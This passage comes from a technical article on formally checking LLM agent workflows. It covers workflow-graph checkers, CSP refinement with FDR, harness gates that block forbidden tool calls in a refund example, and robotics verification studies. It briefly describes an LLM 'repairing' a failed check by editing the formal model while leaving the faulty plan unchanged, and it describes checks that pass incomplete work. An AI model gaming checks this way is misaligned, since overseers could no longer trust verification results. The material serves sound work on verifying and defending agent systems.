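APSIS found only half of the faults with structural patterns alone. Even the full version missed 22 of the 135, so a workflow that passes may still contain faults. Still, it found 36 previously unreported bugs in published open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 33 of them by the time of the paper. One was in a sample workflow that returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, the same kind of mistake as the refund shortcut.

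Another way to check more than the shape of the graph is to give each step a contract stating what must be true before the step and what it will make true. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check that earlier steps establish whatever each later step needs. For example, the check fails if "pay" needs an approved amount but "approve" records only a yes. Workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94% on programming and paper-reading tasks, which suggests that the check picks out better-designed workflows. But the proof assumes that the language model fulfils its contract at every step, and a language model also writes the contracts from the developer's instructions.

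### When the graph differs from the program

The pair search covers every path in the extracted graph, so an error in the graph can invalidate the result. Some errors only cause false alarms. In LangGraph, a branch can call a function that returns the name of the next node. According to the reference page for LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, if the developer doesn't declare the possible results, the drawn graph shows that the branch can lead to any node. An undeclared branch at "ask" would appear to lead straight to "pay", and a checker working from that drawing would report a violation that can't happen. Agentproof also follows impossible branches, which cause an unmeasured number of further false alarms.

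Missing edges are more dangerous. A LangGraph node can also return a "Command" object that names the next node during the run. In *Visualizing graph when using Command object without edges*, a post on LangChain's forum, Isuru describes nodes that appear unconnected in the drawing for this reason. If "classify" used a "Command" to jump to "pay", the drawing would not show the shortcut and the workflow would pass. In *ToolNode returns Command.goto cause wrong graph in studio*, another user, FlyingCarlos, was advised to declare each node's possible destinations. That makes the graph reliable only if the code follows the declaration. APSIS treats any edge it can't resolve as unsafe.

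Agentproof can also mistake what a node does. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies human steps by looking for the word "human" in the node's name. It would classify the "ask" node as a language-model step and wrongly report that the refund workflow has no human step. It would also classify a node called "humanize_reply" as a human step, even if the node only makes the text friendlier, and so could miss that a workflow has no human step. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for the markers that make LangGraph pause for input. Their extraction found every node and edge in 27 simplified examples, but they have not tested it on the variety of code that developers write.

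Even a perfect graph can show only that every path passes through a checking step, not that the step checks anything. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined a catalogue of automated checks on agents' work that had already passed review, and found 47 that could pass even when a piece of work was missing. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that did not appear in that list.

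All these results apply only to the graph the checker read. If the agent adds steps or changes transitions while it runs, someone has to check the new graph. Many agents have no such graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used a variant of the plain loop, where the model picks its next action each time.

### One recorded run or all possible runs

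*AgentVerify*, published in April 2026, calls itself a model-checking framework, but its best results come from analysing recorded runs. This differs from the pair search because a recorded run is a single path, and feeding its events to the rule machine gives an exact answer about that path only. For example, the log of a properly approved €40 refund passes even if the workflow still contains the shortcut for small refunds.

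The 86.67% "verification accuracy" mentioned earlier comes from this analysis of recorded runs. It amounts to 13 of the 15 scenarios, all run with agents built on GPT-4 Turbo. A simpler method, which checks conditions just before and after each action and ignores the order of events, reached 80%, or 12 of 15. Temporal logic did better by only one scenario, and the paper found no statistically significant difference. The framework's live monitor scored 6.67%, or one of 15. The paper attributes this to violations that stretched over more steps than the monitor could track, but that can explain only the failures in the seven hard scenarios. The monitor also failed on most of the eight easy ones, in which a single step breaks the rule.

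The method is meant to be sound, so if the events and rules are right, checking a finite trace is a mechanical calculation that finds every violation. A missed violation must come from a wrong mapping to events, a missing or badly written rule, or a bug in the checker. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well people set up the check for these 15 scenarios. It isn't the probability that a "safe" verdict is correct for another agent.

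*AgentVerify* defines accuracy as the average of precision and recall, but for every method in its results, the reported accuracy equals 100% minus the share of violations missed, so it appears to leave out false alarms. For the analysis of recorded runs, the paper reports 95.33% on the easy scenarios and 78% on the hard ones, but no whole number of correct answers gives either figure, even with the three repetitions combined.

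### When a language model writes the model

Some agents write a plan in ordinary English before they act, so there is no program to extract a graph from. A language model can translate the plan into a formal model for a checker. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, using the model checker NuSMV. The language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into a rule that changes the variables only if the action's preconditions hold. A counter named "stage" keeps the actions in order. NuSMV then checks that the goal eventually becomes true. For example, if payment requires approval but the plan puts payment first, the payment rule has no effect and the goal never becomes true.

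| Method | F1 score | Plans without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 writes a model, NuSMV checks it | 96.30% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 judges the plan directly | 99.65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o writes a model, NuSMV checks it | 51.48% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o judges the plan directly | 79.95% | 0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The scores exclude plans where the language model's output could not be parsed. Counting these as errors would lower the accuracy of GPT-5 with NuSMV from 95.89% to about 89%. So on this test the formal step made the verdicts worse, and GPT-5 took about three times as long with it.

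Ramani and colleagues rightly argue that direct judgements offer no formal guarantee. NuSMV does offer one, but it covers only the model that GPT-5 wrote, and the researchers found that some of these models passed without fully reflecting the plan. The proof does not show that the variables describe the real situation, that each action has the right preconditions and effects, or that the agent will follow the plan. A person can still read the formal model and look for mistakes, which is harder with a verdict alone.

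Generated models can be wrong in ways that a checker can't detect. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes a case where another system modelled a search for a function's smallest value. The model checker accepted the model, but it was correct only when the smallest value was 3. A refund model that works only for the amount in its example would also pass.

Developers often send counterexamples back to the language model so that it can repair its work. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports that this is necessary because many first versions compile but fail some requirements. However, when a counterexample shows a real fault in the plan, a language model that may edit anything can remove the violation from the formal model and leave the plan unchanged. It is safer to settle the rules first and require every repair to correspond to a change in the plan or a documented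 translation error. In *VeriPlan* (2025), the user confirms the rules and how strictly they apply before the checker runs, then receives a list of any rules that the plan breaks. The translation of the plan can still be wrong.

One way to test a translation is to turn the formal version back into English, formalise that English again, and have a program check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports doing this for two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so a failure is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both formal versions can contain the same mistake. If "pay after approval" becomes a formula that means "pay after asking for approval",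 accurate translation into English and back will reproduce the error, and the two formulas will match.

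## Modelling agents as communicating processes and checking refinement

The refund system involves several parties, and one of them can end up waiting for a message that another will never send. In *DPBench* (2026), groups of five language-model agents that had to pick up shared resources at the same moment, without exchanging messages, blocked one another permanently in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A workflow graph treats the system as one program that is always at a single node. CSP instead describes each party as a separate process, and a checker works out what the processes can do together.

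### The refund system in CSP

The simplest process is `STOP`, which does nothing. The process `a -> P`, called a prefix, waits for the event `a` and then behaves like `P`. For example, `verify -> ask -> STOP` verifies a customer, asks an employee for approval and then stops. Recursion makes a process repeat, so `P = verify -> ask -> P` starts again after each request.

CSP has two kinds of choice. In an external choice, `P [] Q`, the environment decides. The process offers the first events of both `P` and `Q`, and whichever event happens determines how it continues. In an internal choice, `P |~| Q`, the process decides without any influence from its environment. A web form with an "approve" button and a "reject" button offers an external choice, because it accepts either click. Seen from the rest of the system, the employee's choice of button is internal.

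Three lines describe a refund agent with a fixed routine, the employee, and the two together. The event in which the employee turns down a refund is called `reject` because "refuse" has a technical meaning in CSP.

```
AGENT    = verify -> ask -> (approve -> pay -> AGENT [] reject -> AGENT)
APPROVER = ask -> (approve -> APPROVER |~| reject -> APPROVER)
SYSTEM   = AGENT [| {ask, approve, reject} |] APPROVER
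```

`AGENT` verifies the customer, asks for approval and accepts either answer. If the refund is approved, it pays. Either way, it then starts on the next refund. `APPROVER` waits for a request and chooses the answer itself. `SYSTEM` runs the two in parallel. An event in the set between the bars happens only when both processes are ready for it, and then it happens in both at once. Each process performs its other events alone, so `AGENT` can verify a customer without waiting for `APPROVER`. The introduction *CSP* (2014) illustrates shared events with a vending machine, where a person inserting a coin and the machine detecting it can't happen separately.

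The shop's rule is also a process:

```
U = verify -> V [] approve -> U
V = verify -> V [] approve -> A
A = verify -> A [] approve -> A [] pay -> V
```

These are the permitted states of the refund machine described earlier: customer unverified (`U`), verified with no unused approval (`V`), and verified with one unused approval (`A`). The CSP version omits the earlier machine's violation state because a CSP rule lists only what may happen. `U` and `V` have no `pay`, so they forbid payment.

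`ask` and `reject` don't appear in the rule, but `SYSTEM` performs both. The hiding operator in `SYSTEM \ {ask, reject}` turns them into internal steps, written τ, which the environment can neither observe nor prevent.

*Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) defines these operators and several others in one line each. One of them, interrupt, lets a second process take over at any time, which suits agents. For example, `SYSTEM /\ (stop -> SKIP)` adds a stop button to the refund system. `SKIP` means successful termination, so a checker won't report a deliberate stop as a deadlock.

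### Traces refinement, and why doing nothing passes

In the traces model, the meaning of a process is the set of all finite sequences of visible events that it can perform. A few rules are enough to calculate this set for most processes:

- traces(`STOP`) = {⟨⟩}, where ⟨⟩ is the empty trace
- traces(`a -> P`) contains ⟨⟩ and every trace of `P` with `a` put in front
- traces(`P [] Q`) = traces(`P |~| Q`) = traces(`P`) ∪ traces(`Q`)

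A process P refines a specification S in this model if traces(P) ⊆ traces(S). In the input language of the checker FDR, the refund check is

```
assert U [T= SYSTEM \ {ask, reject}
```

The specification is on the left, and `T` stands for traces. The check passes because every payment in `SYSTEM` comes immediately after an approval, which follows a verification, and `U` permits all of these sequences.

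Roscoe shows that any condition on individual traces that some process can meet can also be written as a process. This is the most permissive process that meets the condition, and refining it is the same as satisfying the condition. Refinement also helps with large systems. It is transitive, so a developer can move from rule to design to detailed design and check each step separately. And if P refines S, then replacing S with P in any larger system gives a system that refines the original.

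The weakness of the traces model is that `STOP` refines every process, because its only trace is the empty one, which every process has. A refund agent that crashes on startup therefore passes the refund check and every other traces check.

### A deadlock that traces cannot show

Suppose the employee wants to read a summary of the case before approving, but the developer has written the agent to send its summary with the payment, after the approval:

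```
AGENT2    = verify -> approve -> summary -> pay -> AGENT2
APPROVER2 = summary -> approve -> APPROVER2
SYSTEM2   = AGENT2 [| {summary, approve} |] APPROVER2
```

After `verify`, the agent is ready only for `approve` and the employee only for `summary`. Both events need both parties, so neither can happen and the system deadlocks. The traces check still passes, because the only traces of `SYSTEM2` are ⟨⟩ and ⟨verify⟩, and the rule permits both.

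The failures model records what a process can refuse as well as what it can do. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process may refuse indefinitely after s. The model records refusals only in stable states, where no internal step (τ) is available, because a process that can take an internal step will soon do so and may then accept something else. A process can deadlock after s exactly when it has the failure (s, Σ), where Σ is the set of all events. `SYSTEM2` has the failure (⟨verify⟩, Σ), so it can deadlock after `verify`.

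P refines S in the failures model if traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S). The specification for freedom from deadlock is a process that repeatedly makes an internal choice among all events. It may refuse almost anything, but never everything at once. FDR has this check built in:

```
assert SYSTEM2 :[deadlock free [F]]
```

It fails after the trace ⟨verify⟩.

Failures also distinguish the two kinds of choice, which have identical traces. The web form can refuse neither `approve` nor `reject`. The employee can refuse `approve` after deciding to reject, or `reject` after deciding to approve, but not both together. Every refusal of the form is also a refusal of the employee, so the form refines the employee in the failures model, but the employee does not refine the form.

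### A gate that only refuses

`AGENT` follows a fixed routine, but a language model may call any tool at any time. The natural model is an internal choice over its tools. To enforce the shop's policy, the developer can run the rule itself alongside the model as a gate:

```
LLM   = verify -> LLM |~| ask -> LLM |~| pay -> LLM
GATED = (LLM [| {ask} |] APPROVER) [| {verify, approve, pay} |] U
```

This system can't break the rule, whatever the model chooses. The events `verify`, `approve` and `pay` happen only when the gate takes part, so they can occur only in an order that `U` allows.

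The deadlock check fails immediately, however, with the empty trace as its counterexample. If the language model's first choice is to pay, the three processes block every event between them:

| Process | Situation | Events it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `LLM` | has chosen `pay` | `verify`, `ask` |
| `APPROVER` | is waiting for a request | `approve`, `reject` |
| `U`, the gate | customer unverified | `pay` |

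Neither the language model nor the gate can deadlock alone, because `LLM` always offers a next event and the gate accepts `verify` in every state. Their combination deadlocks when `LLM` has selected an event that the gate doesn't allow. In a real harness, this corresponds to code that drops a forbidden call and sends nothing back, so the run waits for a result that never arrives.

The fault can also depend on timing. Suppose the model verifies the customer, asks for approval and then chooses `pay` before the employee answers. The call waits at the gate. The payment goes through if the employee approves the refund, but the system deadlocks if the employee rejects it.

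Roscoe gives an older example of the same fault. A customer at a cash machine requests £50 and will then accept only money. If the machine refuses the request, the two deadlock. Roscoe points out that this happens only because the machine decides internally. If the model used an external choice there, the customer's readiness for cash would make the machine pay out, and the check would miss the fault.

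Anyone modelling a language model faces the same decision. Roscoe and Lawrence, in *Modelling and analysing a simple blockchain using CSP and FDR*, describe two standard processes, RUN and CHAOS, that can perform any sequence of events from a given set. `LLM` can do so too, so a traces check gives the same answer for all three. They differ only in what they can refuse:

| Process | What it may refuse at any point | What it assumes about the language model |
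|---|---|---|
| RUN | no tool | It would accept any tool, and the harness picks one |
| `LLM` | any set of tools except the full set | It picks one tool and waits for the result |
| CHAOS | any set of tools, including the full set | It may also stop calling tools |

The gated system passes the deadlock check if RUN replaces `LLM`, because the gate then in effect chooses for the model. This is accurate only if the harness gets a list of acceptable actions from the model and carries out a permitted one. CHAOS fails the deadlock check even without a gate because it can stop at any time, but it suits safety checks, where the model should be as unrestricted as possible. Roscoe and Lawrence treat dishonest blockchain participants similarly, letting them do anything they could really do, which excludes breaking encryption. `LLM` is the right choice for finding deadlocks between a working language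 model and its harness.

### Returning an error

One repair is to make the gate answer every request. This requires splitting a payment into the model's request, `call`, and the outcome, which is either `pay` or `error`:

```
LLM1 = verify -> LLM1 |~| ask -> LLM1
       |~| call -> (pay -> LLM1 [] error -> LLM1)

U1 = verify -> V1 [] approve -> U1 [] call -> error -> U1
V1 = verify -> V1 [] approve -> A1 [] call -> error -> V1
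A1 = verify -> A1 [] approve -> A1 [] call -> pay -> V1

GATED1 = (LLM1 [| {ask} |] APPROVER)
         [| {verify, approve, call, pay, error} |] U1
```

The gate now accepts `call` in every state, and `LLM1` uses an external choice to leave the outcome to the gate, so the deadlock is gone. Roscoe similarly repairs the cash-machine customer by adding a branch that accepts a refusal. The customer and machine can still deadlock, because the machine sometimes keeps the card while the customer waits for it. A process therefore needs a branch for every reply it might receive.

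Any program that always picks one of the three tools and accepts both outcomes of a payment call refines `LLM1`, so the result also applies to it. An LLM that stops responding refines `LLM1` only in the traces model, so the safety result still holds but the deadlock result does not.

The repair introduces a different fault, because the model can endlessly request a forbidden payment, receive an error and request it again. Someone who watches only verifications, approvals and payments sees nothing happen during this loop. In CSP, hiding `call` and `error` turns the loop into an infinite series of internal steps, called a divergence.

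Neither the traces model nor the failures model detects divergence. The process `LOOP = call -> error -> LOOP` only repeats the forbidden request. When both events are hidden, its only trace is ⟨⟩, and it has no failures because it never reaches a stable state. It therefore refines every specification in both models, just as `STOP` refines every specification in the traces model.

The failures-divergences model adds the set of traces after which a process can diverge. P refines S if both its failures and its divergences are subsets of those of S. Once a process can diverge, the model treats it as able to do anything, refuse anything and diverge again. With `call` and `error` hidden, `GATED1` therefore fails the refund rule in this model, with the loop of errors as the counterexample, although it can never make a forbidden payment.

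| Model | What it records | A useless agent that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | sequences of visible events | one that stops at once |
| Failures | also what the process can refuse in stable states | one that is busy internally for ever |
| Failures-divergences | also where endless internal activity can begin | one that looks up orders for ever, if lookups are visible and the specification allows them |

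The developer can remove the loop by limiting the number of consecutive errors. After the third error, for example, the gate could pass the case to an employee, which is a visible event. The gate then needs extra states to count the errors.

### Offering only the permitted tools

The other repair prevents forbidden requests. Before each choice, the gate sends the model a list of the tools that are currently allowed. In outline:

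```
LLM2 = offer?menu -> (|~| t : menu @ t -> LLM2)
A2   = offer!{verify, ask, pay} -> (verify -> A2 [] ask -> A2 [] pay -> V2)
```

Here `offer!` sends a value and `offer?menu` receives it under the name `menu`. The model then makes an internal choice among the tools on the menu, and the gate accepts all of them. In the state `V2`, the menu contains only `verify` and `ask`. (The full gate must also accept approvals while the model is choosing.)

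This design has no loop of forbidden payment requests, but it works only if the menu is never empty, since FDR's language doesn't define an internal choice among no options. The permissions must also not shrink between the offer and the choice. If an employee can withdraw an approval then, the model may choose `pay` from an outdated menu, and the original deadlock returns. The harness must also restrict the language model's output to the listed names, because the model produces text and could otherwise name a tool that isn't on the menu.

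An error reply wastes a call, but it prevents the deadlock for any output at any moment. A harness that uses menus should therefore still return an error for any call that no longer matches the current permissions. The menu keeps these errors rare.

### How FDR checks refinement

*FDR3*, by Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the third version of FDR decides whether one process refines another. The tool first evaluates the script, replacing functions and conditions with plain combinations of CSP operators. It then compiles both processes into labelled transition systems.

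FDR usually works out the combined states of a parallel process as its search reaches them, rather than all in advance. Roscoe explains that the tool fully expands the small recursive components and keeps the parallel, hiding and renaming operators as rules for combining their steps. For `SYSTEM`, it stores the four states of `AGENT`, the four states of `APPROVER` and the rules. Only six of the sixteen combinations are reachable.

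Next, FDR normalises the specification by converting it into an equivalent system with no internal steps and at most one successor for each event in each state. For example, after `ask`, the specification `ask -> approve -> STOP |~| ask -> reject -> STOP` could be in either branch, so an implementation may continue with `approve` or `reject`. FDR must therefore track the set of states that the specification could be in. A specification with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so 20 states could become more than a million. The refund rule does not expand this way, because each event already leads from each state to at most one other.

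FDR then searches pairs made of a specification state and an implementation state, much like the search over workflow graphs. When the implementation performs a visible event, the specification must perform it too, and if it can't, FDR has found a violation. When the implementation takes an internal step, the specification stays where it is. For the refund check, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the rule in `U` and the agent ready to verify. After `verify`, the rule is in `V`.
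2. The hidden request leaves the rule in `V`, and so does the employee's decision, which splits the search into two branches.
3. In one branch, `approve` takes the rule to `A`, and `pay` takes it back to `V`, with the agent ready for the next refund.
4. In the other branch, the hidden rejection leads to the same pair.
5. The next `verify` leads to a pair that the search has already seen, so the search ends after seven pairs.

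For a failures check, FDR also compares refusals whenever the implementation is in a stable state. A failures-divergences check also looks for loops of internal steps, which makes it slower. Roscoe usually rules out divergence separately and then runs the failures check.

Like the workflow search, this one finds a shortest counterexample first. The introduction to *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (2025) describes a Mars rover whose software suffered from priority inversion, a fault in which a low-priority task holds up a more important one. When engineers modelled the system in CSP, FDR found the error immediately and returned a trace showing how it could occur.

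The work of searching grows in proportion to the number of implementation states, but the work of normalising a specification can grow exponentially with its size, so it helps to keep specifications small. Roscoe and Lawrence do this with watchdogs, which are processes that run alongside the system without affecting it and raise an error event when something goes wrong. The watchdog counts as part of the implementation, so the specification only has to forbid the error event.

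CSP can also express the policy with unlimited stored approvals, which is beyond any finite-state machine:

```
V(n) = approve -> V(n+1) [] n > 0 & pay -> V(n-1)
```

The condition `n > 0` allows a payment only if an unused approval exists. FDR can't check against this process directly. Roscoe's remedy is to check the system against a finite specification that refines the intended one, such as one that allows at most five stored approvals. If the system refines this stricter specification, it also refines the original, because refinement is transitive.

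### What refinement checks cannot express

Murray's *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP* identifies which properties refinement can and can't express for processes that never diverge and choose among finitely many options. Refinement can express every safety property, in a broad sense that includes freedom from deadlock. The proof sometimes uses infinite processes, so it doesn't guarantee that FDR can run every such check.

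Refinement can also express some liveness properties. To require that an agent keeps producing answers, a developer can hide every other event and compare the result with a process that only answers:

```
ANSWERS = answer -> ANSWERS
assert ANSWERS [FD= SYSTEM3 \ others
```

If `SYSTEM3` can run forever without answering, hiding the events in that run creates a divergence, and the check fails. The check also fails if the agent gets stuck before answering, because it then refuses `answer`.

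A language model that is free to choose any tool will always fail this check, since it may look up orders for ever. The developer may want to exclude such runs by assuming fairness, for example that an event which is available again and again must eventually happen. Murray proved that no refinement check can express "the agent eventually answers" under this assumption, in any of the standard CSP models that suit FDR. The proof compares these processes:

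```
B    = lookup -> B |~| answer -> B
B(0) = lookup -> B(0) [> answer -> B(0)
B(n) = lookup -> B(n-1) |~| answer -> B(n-1)     for n > 0
```

The operator `[>` is a timeout. `B(0)` may briefly offer `lookup`, but if nothing happens it settles on offering `answer`. Each `B(n)` makes n free choices and then behaves like `B(0)`, so under the fairness assumption it must eventually answer. `B` can choose `lookup` every time, so it may never answer. All these processes have the same traces. If a refinement check rejects `B`, it does so because of finitely many finite observations, and for a large enough n, `B(n)` produces the same observations. The check would then wrongly reject `B(n)` too.

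The example also shows that a fairness assumption would achieve little for language-model agents. Murray's fairness conditions apply to events that are on offer, and they allow a process such as `LLM` to ignore one branch of an internal choice for ever. A deadline or step limit in the harness doesn't need a fairness assumption.

Other properties concern what is possible. "The agent can complete a refund" is true if at least one run does so, but a refinement may remove that run. For one particular model, we can check this kind of property with the search described earlier for a trace with a payment. No refinement check can express the stronger property that a payment remains possible in every refinement of the model, however the developers resolve its internal choices.

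Murray found the same limit for questions of authority. To test whether one agent in a team makes payments possible, one can compare the whole system with a version that blocks all of that agent's events. If payments are possible only in the full system, the agent makes them possible. But a refinement check can't establish in general that an agent lacks this influence in every refinement of the system.

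Other search methods avoid some of these limits. The checker PAT, which also accepts a version of CSP, looks for loops in the state graph that violate a liveness property and discards those that the fairness assumption excludes. In *Model Checking under Refinement-closed Notions of Fairness and Its Application*, Williams, de Ruiter and Fokkink (2012) studied model checking under Murray's notion of fairness.

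### Choosing between CSP and temporal logic

Most verification work on agents uses temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues describe the usual method for linear temporal logic (LTL). The checker turns the negation of the formula into an automaton that reads infinite runs and combines it with the system. It then looks for a cycle that the automaton accepts, which gives a run that violates the formula. Because the method works with infinite runs, it can handle fairness by checking a formula such as "if the run is fair, then the agent eventually answers". But the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and a fairness condition for every event makes the formula long.

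LTL is easier to write and read for a single independent rule such as `G ¬delete`, and a developer can add twenty such rules without changing the others. CSP is easier when permissions depend on a phase of the work. The refund rule took two formulas in LTL, one of them nested, but it takes three lines in CSP, which an employee could follow while reading a log. CSP also uses one notation for the rule, the gate and the parties, so a tested rule can serve as the model of a gate.

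An LTL rule places no restriction on events that it doesn't mention, whereas a CSP rule forbids them. If the harness gains a second payment tool called `pay_by_voucher`, the old LTL formula about `pay` still passes, but the CSP refund check fails. The CSP approach is safer but produces more false alarms. Hiding every event that the rule doesn't mention removes this protection, because it hides the new tool as well. It is better to list the hidden events one by one, as in `{ask, reject}`.

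Some requirements concern what an agent must be ready to accept. "A person can always press stop" means that the system never refuses `stop`, and failures record such refusals directly. Ordinary LTL describes the events that happen, so it needs an addition to express that an event is available. Lowe's *Specification of communicating processes* added one and found that the usual failures model doesn't hold enough information to check all the resulting formulas. According to Murray, Lowe instead used the finer refusal-traces model, which records refusals during a run as well as at its end.

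Developers can also combine CSP with LTL. *PAT-Agent* (2025) has language models write a system description in CSP#, a dialect of CSP with ordinary program variables, and then uses PAT to check it against requirements, which can be in LTL. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) monitors a running system, comparing its events with a CSP model and using LTL to predict violations.

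## Using CSP on robots and agent teams, before and during operation

Robotics researchers were using CSP on autonomous systems before language-model agents existed, and their studies show how much work it takes to build a CSP model and what can be learned from it. The agents in the studies from 2020 and 2021 choose actions with ordinary, readable programs rather than a language model. The researchers could therefore verify some of the agents' decisions, which is rarely possible for a language-model agent.

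### Four tools for one rover

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and each message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. The simulated rover has a decision program that drives it between waypoints A, B and C. The program should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high and keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

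When the program decides to move, a client passes the goal to a server that controls the wheels, and the server later returns a result. The arm and the mast each have a client and server of their own. The team checked different parts of this software with different tools:

| Part | Tool | Properties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision program | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | After choosing to move to a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there |
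| Link between sensors and decisions | Dafny | The rover does nothing until wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at B while radiation there is too high |
| Messages between clients and servers | CSP and FDR | Each goal starts on the correct server, and the client eventually gets a result |
| Running simulation | ROSMonitoring, which generates monitors | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the environment counts as "fine" if both are below 5 |

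AJPF alone was not enough because it verifies only agent programs, and its properties can cover only an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. It can't check messages between the clients and servers. CSP is well suited to modelling those messages but has no built-in notion of a belief. Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify the robot's C++ and Python code directly, so they checked a CSP model of the communication instead.

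The four results don't combine into a proof about the whole rover. AJPF showed that the agent will *believe* it has arrived, which would also be true of a rover stuck in sand with a faulty position sensor. The Dafny proof depends on assumptions about sensor readings, and the monitor checks some of these while the simulation runs. The team deferred the problem of how to link the results.

*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes linking the components of a robotic system with contracts. Each component has an assumption A about its input and a guarantee G about its output. Suppose that, for component 1, G₁ eventually holds whenever A₁ holds, and that, for component 2, G₂ eventually holds whenever A₂ holds. If the output of component 1 is the input of component 2, and G₁ implies A₂, then G₂ eventually holds whenever A₁ holds.

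Their example has three components: one detects obstacles, one plans routes around them, and one picks the shortest route. The team formally verified the planner and the route chooser, but the detector may contain a learned component, which they would only test. If the detector overlooks a boulder, the planner may produce a route through the boulder without violating its contract. The proofs would still be correct, but their assumption about the detector would be false.

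### Three agents merging their maps

The 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest required teams of agents to assemble structures from blocks on a grid. Each agent saw only its immediate surroundings and started with its own map, on which its starting position was (0,0). When two agents met, they had to combine their maps. *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Luckcuck and Cardoso, 2021) models the protocol that the winning team used for this.

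Every map has a leader, which at first is the agent that made it. If agent A1 meets agent A2, the protocol works as follows:

1. A1 asks its leader to merge with A2's map.
2. The leader asks A2 for the name of its leader.
3. If the requesting leader has the lower number of the two, it continues. Otherwise, it drops the request.
4. The requesting leader asks the other leader to confirm. If the other leader has lost its map to a third agent in the meantime, it cancels the merge.
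5. If it confirms, the requesting leader merges the maps and tells all the agents on them that it is now their leader.

The third step matters because A2 may have started a merge with A1 at the same moment. A leader handles only one merge at a time, so without a priority rule each could wait for the other to confirm. Under the rule, requests for confirmation go only from lower to higher numbers, so leaders can't wait for one another in a circle.

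In the CSP model, each agent consists of two processes, `AGENT` and `MAP_LEADER`. The confirmation step looks like this in outline:

```
confirm_merge.A1.A2 -> (merge_cancelled.A1.A2 -> SKIP
                     [] merge_confirmed.A1.A2 -> MERGE)
```

The model is only about 440 lines, including comments, but one person worked on it part-time for about 12 months. With three agents, it has 1,597,190 states and 6,334,936 transitions. FDR found no divergence and no nondeterminism, and the slower of the two checks took about nine seconds.

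Luckcuck and Cardoso left out the maps and represented a merge as a single event, so the checks can't find an error in the coordinates. They also left out the procedure by which agents recognise each other, which must work before a merge can begin. Their model has at most three agents, so it excludes merges that directly involve four, which can happen when the two agents that meet follow two others as leaders. Lowe, by contrast, proved by hand that his small model of the Needham-Schroeder protocol was large enough.

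Adding a fourth agent increased the time for simple checks from about one second to 98 seconds on average, and the exhaustive checks used up the computer's 8 GB of memory.

The properties they checked are also weaker than they may appear. Six of the checks determine only whether the model can perform a particular trace, such as one in which a leader without priority has to drop its request. Like tests, these checks are useful after every change to the model, but they don't show that a leader without priority can *never* complete a merge. Showing that would require a refinement check against a rule that forbids it.

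The remaining check concerns the protocol's goal, which is for all agents to end up on one map. A leader performs the event `done` when it leads every agent. If `PROTOCOL` stands for the system with all other events hidden, and `FINISH` for a process that offers `done` and then terminates, the printed check has this form:

```
assert PROTOCOL [FD= FINISH
```

Luckcuck and Cardoso conclude from this check that the agents can't deadlock before they finish. However, FDR treats the process on the left as the specification, so the check tests only whether the protocol can finish. A protocol that sometimes finishes and sometimes gets stuck would also pass, because `done -> SKIP` refines `STOP |~| done -> SKIP`. To show that the agents always finish, the check needs the requirement on the left and the protocol on the right.

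The team won the contest despite many failures during its matches, and the cause of most of them is still unknown. The study reports no fault in the protocol but, because of its simplifications, can't rule the protocol out as a cause.

### Generating CSP from diagrams

Few robotics teams have a year to write CSP by hand. RoboChart, a notation for roboticists, lets them draw state machines instead. Its editor, RoboTool, translates the drawings into CSP for FDR and into a model for PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities.

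Yan, Foster and colleagues extended this to the requirements in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026). Engineers write each requirement by filling in a sentence template, and a program turns the sentences into formal checks. The results become evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The checks can rerun automatically when the design changes, but a person must restate any requirement that changes. The team applied the method to a robot that removes screws, the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller.

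Engineers still need expertise to use generated CSP. Yan and colleagues note that without their templates, engineers can request simple checks, such as freedom from deadlock, in controlled English, but they must understand the generated CSP for more complex refinement checks. Ye and colleagues note that the translation for FDR supports only some of RoboChart's data types and can't handle conditions such as "for every reading".

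Researchers also still normally combine several tools. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) modelled a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops to await recovery when it passes a higher one. They used FDR to check the robot's behaviour and PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. Their software updates the assurance case automatically when a PRISM result changes, but someone has to link the FDR results by hand.

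### A fault in the design of a robot arm

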